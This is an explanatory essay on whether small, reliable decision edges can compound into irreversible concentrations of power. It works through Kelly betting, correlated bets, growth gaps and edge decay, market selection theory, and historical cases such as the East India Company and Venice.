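# Can small, reliable decision advantages compound into irreversible concentrations of power?

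## What is a small reliable edge, and what would count as irreversible power?

A decision advantage is a tendency to choose slightly better than one's rivals when all of them face the same kind of choice, such as which shares to buy, how much to bid for a contract, or whether to settle a lawsuit. The advantage may be too small to notice in any single decision, but it can add up over thousands of them, and an actor that reinvests its gains may grow faster than its rivals. Economists study whether such growth can lead to dominance that no competitor, market or government can undo. More recently, the question has also become part of the study of risks from advanced AI, because an AI system can make the same kind of decision an enormous number of times.

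A much-repeated example of a small, reliable edge comes from finance. Robert Mercer, co-chief executive of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies until 2017, reportedly told a friend that the firm was right on 50.75 percent of its trades, and that "you can make billions that way." The remark appears in Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), but it is second-hand. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) repeats it with the word "allegedly," and Renaissance declined to comment for that article. The number is therefore a very good illustration but less useful as data.

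### What repetition does to a 50.75% bet

Suppose a bettor repeatedly stakes one dollar at even money and wins 50.75% of the time. Each bet earns 1.5 cents on average. After 100 bets, the bettor has a 52% chance of being ahead, an 8% chance of being level and a 40% chance of being behind, so the results are hard to tell from those of coin-flipping. After 10,000 independent bets, the chance of being ahead is about 93%.

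The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many bets, the expected gain is a hundred times larger, but the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, is only ten times larger.

| Number of $1 bets | Expected gain | Typical swing from luck | Chance of being ahead |
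|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50 | $10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | $15 | $32 | 67% |
| 10,000 | $150 | $100 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | practically certain |

All of this assumes that the bets are independent, so that knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict another. Real decisions often aren't independent. A trader with a thousand positions may lose on all of them on the same day because they rest on one mistaken assumption about interest rates. If the average correlation between any two bets is even 0.01, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then 10,000 bets even out luck no better than 99 independent ones would, which puts the bettor back near the top row of the table.

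Being right 50.75% of the time earns nothing if the average loss is about 3% bigger than the average win, or if trading costs 1.5 cents per dollar traded. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor whom Whyte interviewed, thinks Renaissance probably makes many small bets of roughly equal profitability, as a casino does, and suspects that it must execute its trades extremely cheaply. With an edge this small, low trading costs may matter as much as good prediction.

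A trading firm can make 10,000 decisions quickly, but a company with 50 comparable lawsuits a year would need two centuries. After twenty years, the company would only have reached the 1,000 row, with a one-in-three chance that its edge had brought it no advantage.

### Edges, gains and shares

An *edge* is a positive expected gain per decision relative to rivals facing the same kind of decision. The CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) of Zuckerman's history calls quantitative trading a zero-sum game, in which every dollar won is lost by another participant. It quotes James Simons, the founder of Renaissance, as saying that the firm profits from opponents such as a fund manager who keeps guessing which way the French bond market will go. Renaissance would have no edge over an exact copy of itself, however skilled both were. A *reliable edge* is one that persists over many decisions whose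 errors are largely independent, so that luck averages out.

How much an edge yields depends heavily on what the actor does with the winnings. An *additive gain* is roughly the same size for each decision, so the total grows in a straight line. *Compounding* is growth in which each gain enlarges the base on which the next gain is earned. Suppose the same bettor starts with $100. After 100,000 bets, the bettor typically has about $1,600 if each stake is $1, and about $2.2 million if each stake is 1% of the current total. By then, though, the 1% stake is about $22,000, and the result holds only if someone will still take bets of that size at the same odds. An edge's *capacity* is the amount of capital or volume it can bear before further use destroys the profit.

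*Concentration* is the share of an activity's wealth, sales or assets that its largest participants hold. It differs from *turnover*, the rate at which other participants replace the leaders. If the top three firms in an industry always hold 80% of sales, but different firms make up the top three each decade, the industry is concentrated but no firm is entrenched.

*Mean reversion* is the tendency of unusually high performance to fall back towards the average, often because part of it was luck. Advisor Perspectives' *Was Renaissance's Success Luck or Skill and Was It Behind Trump's Victory* (2019) describes the fund manager Bill Miller, whose fund beat the market every year from 1991 through 2005. A coin-flipper would manage that less than once in 32,000 attempts, but there were more than 32,000 funds, so it was no great surprise that one had such a run. The fund then collapsed and essentially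 wiped out its past gains. An observer in 2005 who took those fifteen years as proof of a reliable edge could have been badly wrong.

### Power over prices, over rules and over people

"Power" covers at least three things that are worth keeping apart, because an actor can have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Market power is power over prices and terms. The US Department of Justice, citing the Supreme Court, defines it as the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow, and adds that a small degree of it is very common. Monopoly power is the stronger ability to control prices or exclude competitors. Profit doesn't measure either one. A trading firm can earn a fortune with hardly any market power, because its own large orders tend to move prices against it.

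Political power is power over the rules, including taxes, licences, copyright terms, and who enforces competition law and how strictly. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives firms the means and the motive to seek political power. A firm with a secure future can make believable promises to officials, such as later employment, and a firm with large monopoly profits has more to fear from a hostile government. He describes a loop in which firms use their money to gain political influence, then use that influence to protect their money.

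Coercive power is the ability to compel people by force, such as by arresting them, seizing their property or fighting them. According to Zingales, the largest modern corporations have lawyers, security staff and public relations offices that rival a government's, and lack only the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. Lacking those powers matters a lot, because a company without soldiers or police depends on a state to enforce its contracts and guard its property, and whoever controls the state can in principle withdraw that protection. Companies have occasionally gained coercive power themselves. By 1764 the East India Company, an English trading firm, was the de facto ruler of Bengal and taxed its land.

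Renaissance shows how loosely the three are connected. Zuckerman writes that the firm's wealth gave Simons and his colleagues enormous influence in politics, science and education. Mercer was one of the biggest backers of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but Advisor Perspectives reports that Simons gave $27 million to support Hillary Clinton's, so profits from the same firm funded both sides. Mercer's politics also drew so many complaints from clients that Simons asked him to step down as co-chief executive. It is unclear how much the money changed the election, and the strongest claim that it did comes from Steve Bannon, who worked with the Mercers and had reason to exaggerate their influence. Even if the money did help Trump win, helping a candidate win is much less power than controlling the rules of one's own market.

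### The chain from edge to irreversibility

The worry that small edges could end in permanent dominance depends on five steps: the edge produces steady profit, the profit is reinvested, reinvestment increases the holder's share, the larger share brings influence over rules, and that influence removes any means of correction. Each step can fail even if the others hold.

1. From edge to steady profit. This fails if the decisions are too few or too correlated, or if costs eat the margin. It also fails through *edge decay*, the shrinking of an edge as rivals copy it, prices adjust or conditions change.
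2. From steady profit to reinvestment. An owner may prefer to spend the money, or the edge may have no room for more capital. Mercer's own firm seems to have stopped here: its celebrated Medallion fund closed to outside money in 1993, and it pays out its profits instead of growing.
3. From reinvestment to a growing share. It isn't enough to grow. The actor's share rises only if there is a *growth gap*, a difference between its growth rate and that of its rivals, and the gap has to last.
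4. From a growing share to influence over rules. Other rich people, organised voters and rival industries push back, and they may want opposite things from the same politicians.
5. From influence to the loss of any means of correction. A firm can win most of its battles with regulators for decades and still face courts, elections and newcomers that it doesn't control.

The third step is a very long one. No country now earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that treats the problem as among the world's most pressing. At the other extreme, one actor would be richer than everyone else combined, which some writers on AI call decisive economic advantage.

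If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. At 50% each, it would hold about 3% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why someone who finds every step plausible can still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Multiplying the probabilities this way can mislead, though, because later steps can affect earlier ones. For example, an actor with influence over the rules can use it to slow the copying that would otherwise erode its edge. An actor can also enter the chain partway through, by conquest, inheritance or royal charter, without ever having made slightly better decisions than others.

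Competition law generally does not try to stop the early steps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) restate the European position that a firm may acquire a dominant position on its own merits, "in particular its skills and abilities". The law prohibits abusing dominance, and dominant firms have a special responsibility not to distort competition. An actor that becomes dominant purely by deciding better has broken no rule. This is sensible policy for most purposes, because it avoids punishing firms for being good at what they do, but it means the legal check applies only once the actor is already large.

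### Large, lasting and irreversible leads

Power is *irreversible* here if rivals, markets and political institutions cannot correct it on the timescale that matters without a large outside shock. One way to judge this is to ask which means of correction still work: whether a newcomer could enter, whether customers could leave, and whether a court or legislature could order a change and have the order obeyed. These questions are a better guide than size, since a firm with 90% of a market and an independent competition authority above it may be easier to correct than a firm with 40% that picks its own regulator.

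Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, had a large but reversible lead. Anyone could have copied its idea of a bright, family-friendly shop, but once the company had shops across many cities, a competitor had to match the whole network, which Zingales describes as a huge barrier to entry. That barrier stopped mattering when people began renting films over the internet. American courts make a similar distinction between a large market position and a secure one. *Monopolization and Related Offenses*, a legal text, cites a 1989 appeals ruling that a temporary ability to charge monopoly prices will not support a monopolisation claim, and a 1988 ruling that even a high market share is not enough where entry barriers are low.

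The East India Company's founding grant, in 1600, was for fifteen years, but its monopoly lasted much longer. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough shares in it to force a merger, and a £3.2 million loan to the Treasury secured the monopoly again. The Company got it renewed by lobbying and bribery each time it ran out. Parliament ended it for most goods in 1813 and for tea in 1833, 233 years after it began. Since Parliament could end it by legislating, the monopoly was reversible all along, at least on paper. But "the timescale that matters" depends a good deal on whose life is in question. The monopoly ended too late to help a merchant shut out of the India trade in 1620, or the people of Bengal who died in the famine that followed the drought of 1769, after the Company had raised its land tax. Zingales puts those deaths at more than ten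 million.

Medieval Venice comes closest to an irreversible lead. Between 1297 and 1323, its richest merchant families made membership of the Great Council, the city's parliament, hereditary. They then reserved the most lucrative long-distance trade for Council members. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) assembled the names of 8,178 members elected between 1261 and 1296 and found that the leading families had been losing seats to newcomers just before the closure. Their advantage was eroding in the ordinary way, and they used their power over the rules to stop it. Marriage records from 1400 to 1599 show that the families that had dominated the old Council were at the centre of the alliances that controlled the galley trade, the richest part of Venetian commerce. The republic lasted until a large outside shock, the arrival of Napoleon's army in 1797.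 But Venetian fortunes came from geography, lucky political events and risky voyages, not from a hit rate slightly better than everyone else's, so Venice provides evidence about the last two steps of the chain but very little about the first three.

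## How fast can a small edge compound?

The example of Venice's merchants starts near the end of the chain. The first three steps, from an edge to a growing share, are largely arithmetic. Depending on the assumptions, the holder of a tiny edge can become richer than the rest of the world within two years, or end up with only about twice its original share however long it waits.

### The stake that grows fastest

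How fast capital compounds depends on how much of it the actor risks each time. With a 50.75% chance of winning an even-money bet, each dollar staked adds 1.5 cents to the expected gain, so a bettor maximizes expected wealth by staking everything every time. After ten such bets, expected wealth has risen by 16%. But the bettor has money left only after winning all ten, which has about a 1 in 900 chance of happening. The 16% comes entirely from that case, in which the original sum grows 1,024-fold.

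Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed a better target. John Kelly worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before anyone else hears them, but with some errors. The gambler stakes a fixed fraction *f* of current capital on each game. A win multiplies capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the logarithm of capital grows on average, per bet, by

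*g*(*f*) = *p* log(1 + *f*) + *q* log(1 − *f*),

where *p* is the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing. This is largest when *f* = *p* − *q*, a rule now known as the Kelly criterion. For even-money bets, the best stake is therefore the same size as the edge. At a hit rate of 50.75%, it is 1.5% of capital.

With that stake, capital grows by about 0.011% per bet and doubles in about 6,200 bets. Kelly also found that the best growth rate, in doublings per bet, equals the information the wire carries, in bits per bet. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a fair coin toss. A forecaster who is right 50.75% of the time gets one bit of useful information about every 6,200 decisions, which is why capital takes that many bets to double.

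At that rate, a firm that placed one bet every five minutes, day and night, would make about 100,000 bets a year, and its capital would typically grow about 77,000-fold. If it started with $1 million, it would end the year with $77 billion, and would need someone to accept an even-money bet of more than $1.1 billion as its next one. By the end of the second year, its capital would be many times the world's annual output.

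Nothing like this happens, so something other than the edge must set the limit. Kelly observed that if an outcome pays too well, people bet on it repeatedly, and their bets push the odds back towards fair. He thought the same feedback probably operates in stock market speculation. This feedback is one reason edges have limited capacity.

Kelly also wrote that applying the theory outside gambling requires that the actor be able to reinvest its profits and vary how much it commits to each opportunity. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, his gains add up but don't compound. Many business decisions meet these conditions poorly. The company with 50 comparable lawsuits a year can't put exactly 1.5% of its capital into each one, and even if it could, it would need about 120 years to double its money.

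### Betting too much

For small edges, the growth rate is close to *ef* − *f*²/2, where *e* is the edge and *f* is the stake. The first term is the expected gain. The second is the growth lost to fluctuation, because a gain doesn't make up for a loss of the same percentage. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves you 1% down. Doubling the stake doubles the expected gain but quadruples the reduction, so at about twice the Kelly stake the two are equal and growth stops.

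| Stake, as a share of capital | Typical growth per bet | What $100 typically becomes after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (half Kelly) | 0.008% | $232 |
| 1.5% (Kelly) | 0.011% | $308 |
| 3% (twice Kelly) | about zero | $100 |
| 4.5% (three times Kelly) | −0.034% | $3 |

The bettor in the bottom row has the same edge as the others, and every one of those 10,000 bets was favourable.

Even bettors who stake the full Kelly amount risk large losses along the way. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting in blackjack, used Kelly's rule for decades in casinos and then in securities markets. Thorp (2006) calculates in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that a Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to some fraction of the starting capital is about equal to that fraction, so the bettor has a 50% chance of being down to half at some point.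 By Thorp's formula, staking half the Kelly amount cuts that chance to one in eight and still gives three-quarters of the maximum growth. In Thorp's experience, most cautious bettors stake less than the full amount.

They have another good reason to, which is that nobody knows their own edge exactly. A bettor whose true hit rate is 50.75% has about a 7% chance of winning more than 51.5% of the first 10,000 bets. Anyone who took that record at face value would then stake over 3% and stop growing. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) offers a correction, which is to multiply the estimated Kelly stake by

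*s*² / (*s*² + *τ*²),

where *s*² is the variance of true edges across the strategies an investor might pick, and *τ*² is the variance of the error in measuring them. If the errors vary as much as the true edges do, the right stake is half the estimated one, and staking the full amount gives no growth at all.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could turn predictions into growth. Each model received a bankroll, decades of football data and real bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and had to build its own betting system. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best lost 8% on average, and only 3 of the 25 attempts ended in profit. Grady and colleagues say the models adapted poorly and failed to allow for errors in their own estimates. These models were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.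 The test was also hard because the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%. At such odds, someone who was right on 50.75% of evenly balanced outcomes would lose nearly four cents per dollar staked.

### Ruin before the edge pays

A bettor who always stakes a fraction of current capital never quite reaches zero. Many actors can't keep shrinking their stakes this way because their decisions have a minimum size, so they face gambler's ruin, the risk that a run of losses wipes them out.

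Suppose the bettor has 100 units and always stakes one. Let *r* be the chance of ever being one unit down. This can happen if the bettor loses the first bet, with probability *q*, or wins it, with probability *p*, and then falls two units, with probability *r*². So *r* = *q* + *pr*², which gives *r* = *q*/*p*, or about 0.97. To lose everything, the bettor has to fall by one unit a hundred times over, which has probability (*q*/*p*)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

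An actor with 20 units of capital has a 55% chance of ruin, while one with 1,000 units has a negligible chance. A start-up whose smallest possible project risks a twentieth of its capital is roughly in the 20-unit position, so it will probably go bust eventually even though it decides better than chance. A large company with the same judgement will almost certainly survive, so a small edge is worth much more to an actor that is already big.

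### Many bets, few of them independent

Investment managers have their own formula for the value of repetition, the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989 and which the CFA Institute still teaches to candidates for its exams. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, writes it as

IR = IC × √BR.

The information ratio (IR) is the return a manager earns above a benchmark, divided by the risk taken to earn it. The information coefficient (IC) is a measure of skill, the correlation between forecasts and results. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent bets.

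The law shows how many more bets an investor needs to make up for being right less often. *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) gives an example in which an investor who is right 60% of the time has an information ratio of 0.2 with one bet and 0.9 with twenty. An investor who is right 50.75% of the time has a ratio of only 0.015 with one bet, and needs about 3,600 bets to reach 0.9.

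Grinold's law and Kelly's are closely related. For small edges, the best growth rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is much like the information ratio but measures return against a risk-free asset. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) uses this standard result to judge whether a strategy's claimed record is believable. Combined with Grinold's law, it makes the growth rate half the square of skill, times breadth. For the bettor with 100,000 bets a year, that is 0.015² × 100,000 / 2 = 11.25, and e¹¹·²⁵ is about 77,000, as before. Doubling the number of independent bets doubles the growth rate, while doubling the edge quadruples it.

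"Independent" is carrying a lot of weight here. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, show that *M* bets with a correlation of *C* between every pair reduce risk only as well as

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*C*)

independent bets. As *M* grows, this approaches 1/*C* and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.01, any number of bets is worth at most 100 independent ones.

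| Actual bets | Worth at correlation 0.001 | Worth at correlation 0.01 | Worth at correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

Real correlations between shares are often much higher than 0.01. Medo and colleagues found an average of 0.32 among the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 2004 and 2007, so the 30 were worth about three uncorrelated shares. Even a slight shared risk can greatly reduce breadth. In Menchero's example of 2,500 shares, a single common source of risk with a twentieth of the volatility specific to each share reduces breadth from 2,500 to below 400.

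How much this slows growth depends on how long the shared risk lasts. Suppose the firm with 100,000 bets a year places 400 of them at once on each of 250 trading days, with a correlation of 0.01 within each day and none between days. Each day's bets are equivalent to about 80 independent ones. If the firm can borrow enough to place them all, its capital grows roughly tenfold in a year instead of 77,000-fold. With ten times as many bets a day, its capital would grow only about sixteenfold. If all the year's bets shared the same correlation and the firm had to commit to them at the start, its capital would grow by about 1%.

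Correlation between bets also makes otherwise sensible stakes reckless. Someone who holds 101 bets with a correlation of 0.01, and sizes each as if it were independent, stakes twice the Kelly amount. In a calculation by Medo and colleagues with a 55% hit rate and a correlation of 0.2, an investor who assumed no correlation could lose wealth over time, while one who overestimated the correlation by a similar amount lost only a little growth.

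An actor could try to avoid this by spreading into unrelated fields, but its skill may not transfer. Polakow and Gebbie point out that an analyst who understands South African industrial companies has no particular reason to understand Chinese private equity. More advisers may not help either. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of extra sources can drop very quickly when the sources depend on each other, and the formula for experts is the same as the one for bets. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts' estimates of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of that agreement arises because the experts are right. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a thousand experts would be worth 1.25 independent ones.

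### From growth to share

Let *A* be the actor's wealth and *B* the combined wealth of its rivals, and let both grow at steady rates. The ratio *A*/*B* is the odds of the actor's share: a 1% share means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% share means odds of 1 to 1. The odds grow at the growth gap *γ*, the difference between the two rates:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × e^(*γt*).

A rise from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the rise takes 4.6/*γ* years, or 230 years at a gap of 2 percentage points a year and 46 years at 10 points.

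| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 48 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | 22 |

The early growth looks insignificant to an outsider. With a 10-point gap, an actor's share takes 24 years to rise from 1% to 10%, then another 44 to reach 90%.

The economy's general growth rate cancels out of the formula. An actor growing at 12% a year among rivals growing at 10% gains share no faster than one growing at 2% among rivals that aren't growing. If the actor growing at 12% paid half its profits to its owners while its rivals reinvested everything, it would grow at 6% and lose share, even though it makes better decisions than any of them.

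The growth gap that an edge produces also depends on how many times a year the actor's capital passes through the decision. A high-speed trader may stake its whole capital many times a year. A manufacturer might spend a sum equal to its capital on supplies only once a year. If it pays 1.5% less for them than its rivals do, it grows at most 1.5 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, it would need about 300 years to go from a 1% share to a 50% share.

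A lasting advantage over capable rivals can be extremely hard to detect. Thorp compares two coin-tossing games with edges of 1.0% and 1.1%. With fixed stakes, it takes two million tosses for the better game to have an 84% chance of having paid more.

### What happens when the edge fades

So far we have assumed a permanent gap, which always ends in dominance. Even a gap of 0.01 percentage points a year would eventually raise the actor's share from 1% to more than 99%, though this would take about 92,000 years. In practice, edges usually fade, as trading signals and firms' unusual profits tend to do.

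Suppose the gap starts at *γ*₀ and halves every *h* years. Adding up all the gains from now until the end of time gives a finite total, *γ*₀*h*/ln 2, so the odds can never rise by more than a factor of

e^(*γ*₀*h* / ln 2).

With a starting gap of 10 points a year and a half-life of five years, the total gain in log odds is 0.10 × 5 / 0.693, or about 0.72. Since e⁰·⁷² is about 2.06, the actor's odds roughly double in total. An actor that starts with 1% of the market ends with about 2%, and one that starts with 10% ends with just under 19%. Half of the logarithmic gain comes in the first five years. To get from 1% to 50% before its edge faded, the actor would need either a half-life of at least 32 years or a starting gap of about 64 points a year.

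An edge that never fades but has limited capacity has much the same result. For example, a firm might earn an extra $5 billion a year from its edge, however much capital it has, and invest the proceeds at 5% a year, the same rate at which its rivals grow. The extra $5 billion matters less each year because the rivals are growing. In total, it is worth no more than a single gift of $100 billion at the start. Against rivals with $10 trillion, that raises the firm's odds by 0.01.

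In general, the actor's share approaches 100% if the sum of the gap over all future years grows without limit, and levels off below 100% if that sum is finite. A gap that decays exponentially to zero always has a finite sum. Some slower kinds of decay give an infinite sum, but the share can then grow so slowly that it hardly matters. If a 10-point gap shrinks to half its size after five years, a third after ten and a quarter after fifteen, the sum is infinite, yet the actor needs 49,000 years to get from 1% to 50%. With a gap that decays from 10 points to a permanent half-point, the same rise takes about 780 years.

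The bound applies to a single edge, but an actor may be able to find more. If it finds a new 10-point edge every five years, and each has a five-year half-life, the gaps add up to an average of about 14 points a year. The actor's share then rises from 1% to 50% in about 36 years. A steady supply of new edges can therefore matter more for long-run dominance than the size of any one edge.

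## Does economic theory predict that the best decision-maker ends up owning everything?

The share formula takes the rivals' growth rate as given. In a market, though, traders win money from each other, and each trade changes the price of the next one. Economists have long argued that markets shift wealth to the participants with the most accurate beliefs, a claim known as the *market selection hypothesis*. Under certain assumptions, the hypothesis can be proved, and the most accurate trader ends up with everything. Those assumptions describe investment funds only partly, and ordinary firms hardly at all.

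### From surviving firms to accurate traders

The hypothesis began as a defence of modelling firms as if they maximized profit. Critics had objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do so. Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their reasoning. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that a business that happens to act like a profit-maximizer will gain the resources to expand, while others shrink unless outsiders keep them going. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Alchian's standard was relative. A firm has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf."

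In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner extended the argument to investors. Cootner reasoned that investors who consistently forecast better would grow richer, so their forecasts would have more influence on prices.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley published the first careful test of this idea in 1992, with mixed results. If all traders save at the same rate, those who bet by Kelly's rule eventually own everything. But if nobody bets that way, the winner may not be the best forecaster. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet, and found that among equally patient traders the accurate ones prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better, in their own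 judgment, without someone else doing worse.

### A market in coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader believes the chance of heads is 60%, and another believes it is 55%. Before each toss, both can buy claims that pay a dollar on heads and claims that pay a dollar on tails. Markets are *complete* if people can buy or put together a claim on every event that matters to them, so they can bet on anything they disagree about.

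Blume and Easley (2008) analyze such a market in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Each trader spends a fixed share of wealth every round and saves the rest. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning a 1% gain is worth the same to them however rich they are, they split their savings between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign to each. The 60% trader puts 60 cents of each saved dollar on heads, and the 55% trader puts 55 cents.

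The price of a claim on heads is then the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. Both traders pay the same price, so it cancels out when we compare them. Heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.60/0.55, a rise of 9.1%. Tails multiplies it by 0.40/0.45, a fall of 11.1%. Since heads is more common, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average, per round, by

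0.6 × log(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.45) = 0.0051.

This number is the *relative entropy* of the 55% belief, which measures how far the belief is from the truth. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one, and it is zero only when the belief is correct. If both traders are wrong, the log ratio of their wealth drifts by the difference between the relative entropies of their beliefs, so the less mistaken trader wins.

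At about 0.5% a round, the accurate trader needs about 900 rounds to go from 1% of the wealth to half. Even after that many rounds, there is about a 6% chance that bad luck has left the trader with less than the original 1%.

Small differences in accuracy take much longer to have the same effect, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error. If the other trader believed 59% instead of 55%, the error would be a fifth as large, and the same rise would take about 22,000 rounds.

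As the accurate trader grows richer, the price moves towards 60 cents and leaves less to gain.

| Accurate trader's share of wealth | Price of a claim on heads | Typical growth of the accurate trader's share, per round | Typical growth of the other trader's share, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.05 cents | +0.50% | −0.01% |
| 50% | 57.5 cents | +0.13% | −0.38% |
| 99% | 59.95 cents | almost zero | −0.51% |

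The accurate trader takes over even though its edge has limited capacity here, as real trading edges do. The gap between the two traders' growth rates stays at 0.51 points throughout, because the other trader keeps betting on a wrong belief at steadily worse prices.

That trader could stop the losses by giving up its opinion and dividing its savings in proportion to market prices, much as an index fund does. It would then earn exactly the market's return and keep the same share of total wealth forever. The most accurate trader can take wealth only from people who bet against the market price, and I think this is the most important limit on the argument.

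### Why the loser loses everything

Over many rounds, the frequency of heads settles at 60%, so the average change in the log ratio settles at 0.0051. The log ratio therefore grows without limit, and the less accurate trader's share goes to zero. This would happen even if that trader believed the probability of heads was 59.9%, though the more accurate trader's share would then take about 2.2 million rounds to grow from 1% to half.

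The general proof doesn't assume logarithmic utility. It compares the traders' marginal utilities, the value each places on a little more consumption. The ratio of the less accurate trader's marginal utility to the more accurate trader's grows without limit. Total output is bounded, so the more accurate trader can never consume enough for its marginal utility to fall to zero. The less accurate trader's marginal utility must therefore rise towards infinity, which happens only if its consumption shrinks towards zero.

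Blume and Easley's 2007 article gives the intuition. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but someone is sure the rate is 55%. That person thinks a very long run of tosses with 60% heads is practically impossible, so they gladly give up consumption in that future in return for more in futures that seem possible to them. When the run does come out at 60% heads, they have less to consume.

In these models, regular income doesn't protect the loser, because people can pledge everything they will ever earn. In practice, bankruptcy law and bans on debt bondage stop creditors from collecting on such promises, so a worker who misjudges shares can lose all their savings but not all their future wages.

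Bradford DeLong and three co-authors objected in the early 1990s that overconfident traders take more risk and so can earn higher average returns. Most of these traders might go broke, but the lucky few could grow fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley reply that this argument holds only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, the lucky ones eventually go broke too, like the bettor who stakes everything each time, and the group's share of wealth falls to zero.

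The less accurate trader might also learn from the tosses, which narrows the gap in accuracy over time, but a slower learner can still lose nearly everything. Blume and Easley compare traders who all eventually learn the truth, but some of whom have more unknown quantities to estimate. The slower learners' share of the wealth shrinks toward zero, but very slowly. By Blume and Easley's formula, the ratio of a faster learner's wealth to that of a trader with one extra quantity to estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. For the faster learner to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half, the number of rounds played would have to increase nearly 10,000-fold.

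### Saving can outweigh accuracy

A trader's *discount factor* measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.96 values a unit of benefit next round at 96% of a unit now. In the coin market, the discount factor is also the share of wealth that the trader saves each round.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy.

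Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses nearly all their share of the wealth. Suppose the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.955 and the 55% trader has one of 0.96. Saving more adds 0.0052 a round to the 55% trader's log wealth, while the mistaken belief subtracts 0.0051. The 55% trader therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price of heads settles at the wrong value, 55 cents.

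The reversal is very narrow, with a drift of only 0.013% a round, which would be indistinguishable from luck for roughly 600,000 rounds. But if the less accurate trader's factor were 0.97, the drift would be about 1% a round in its favour, and its share of total wealth could grow from 1% to half in about 440 rounds.

A rival can easily offset a small edge in accuracy by saving slightly more. The benefit of saving more is proportional to the extra saving, while the benefit of accuracy is proportional to the square of the rival's error, so it becomes very small when the error is small. Against a rival who puts the probability at 59%, the accurate trader loses its whole advantage if the rival saves 95.52% of its wealth each round instead of 95.5%.

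Accuracy also matters more relative to patience when traders bet more often. If 0.96 and 0.955 are yearly discount factors, a trader who bets once a year can lose to a rival who has worse judgement but saves more. If they bet on 250 tosses a year, the more accurate trader gains about 1.27 in log wealth each year from accuracy and loses only 0.005 from saving less.

Economic growth complicates the ranking further. The result that only beliefs and patience matter assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, and their attitudes to consumption affect how willing they are to wait, how much they save, and so who survives. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studies a growing economy with complete markets and finds that a single trader still ends up with everything. Survival depends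 on beliefs, but also on tolerance for risk and the habit of judging one's own consumption against a common standard of living, so the survivor need not be the best forecaster.

### Disagreements nobody can bet on

A trader profits from more accurate beliefs only if there is a way to bet on them. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey describes an economy with a single asset that always doubles in value. Two equally patient traders start with equal wealth. One correctly expects the asset to double, while the other always expects it to triple and so saves more. The optimist's larger savings still double each round, and after ten rounds the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

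The paper acknowledges that the example is contrived. If the accurate trader could sell the optimist claims that paid only when the asset tripled, the optimist would keep buying them even though they were worthless. Without such claims, the accurate trader can't profit from being right.

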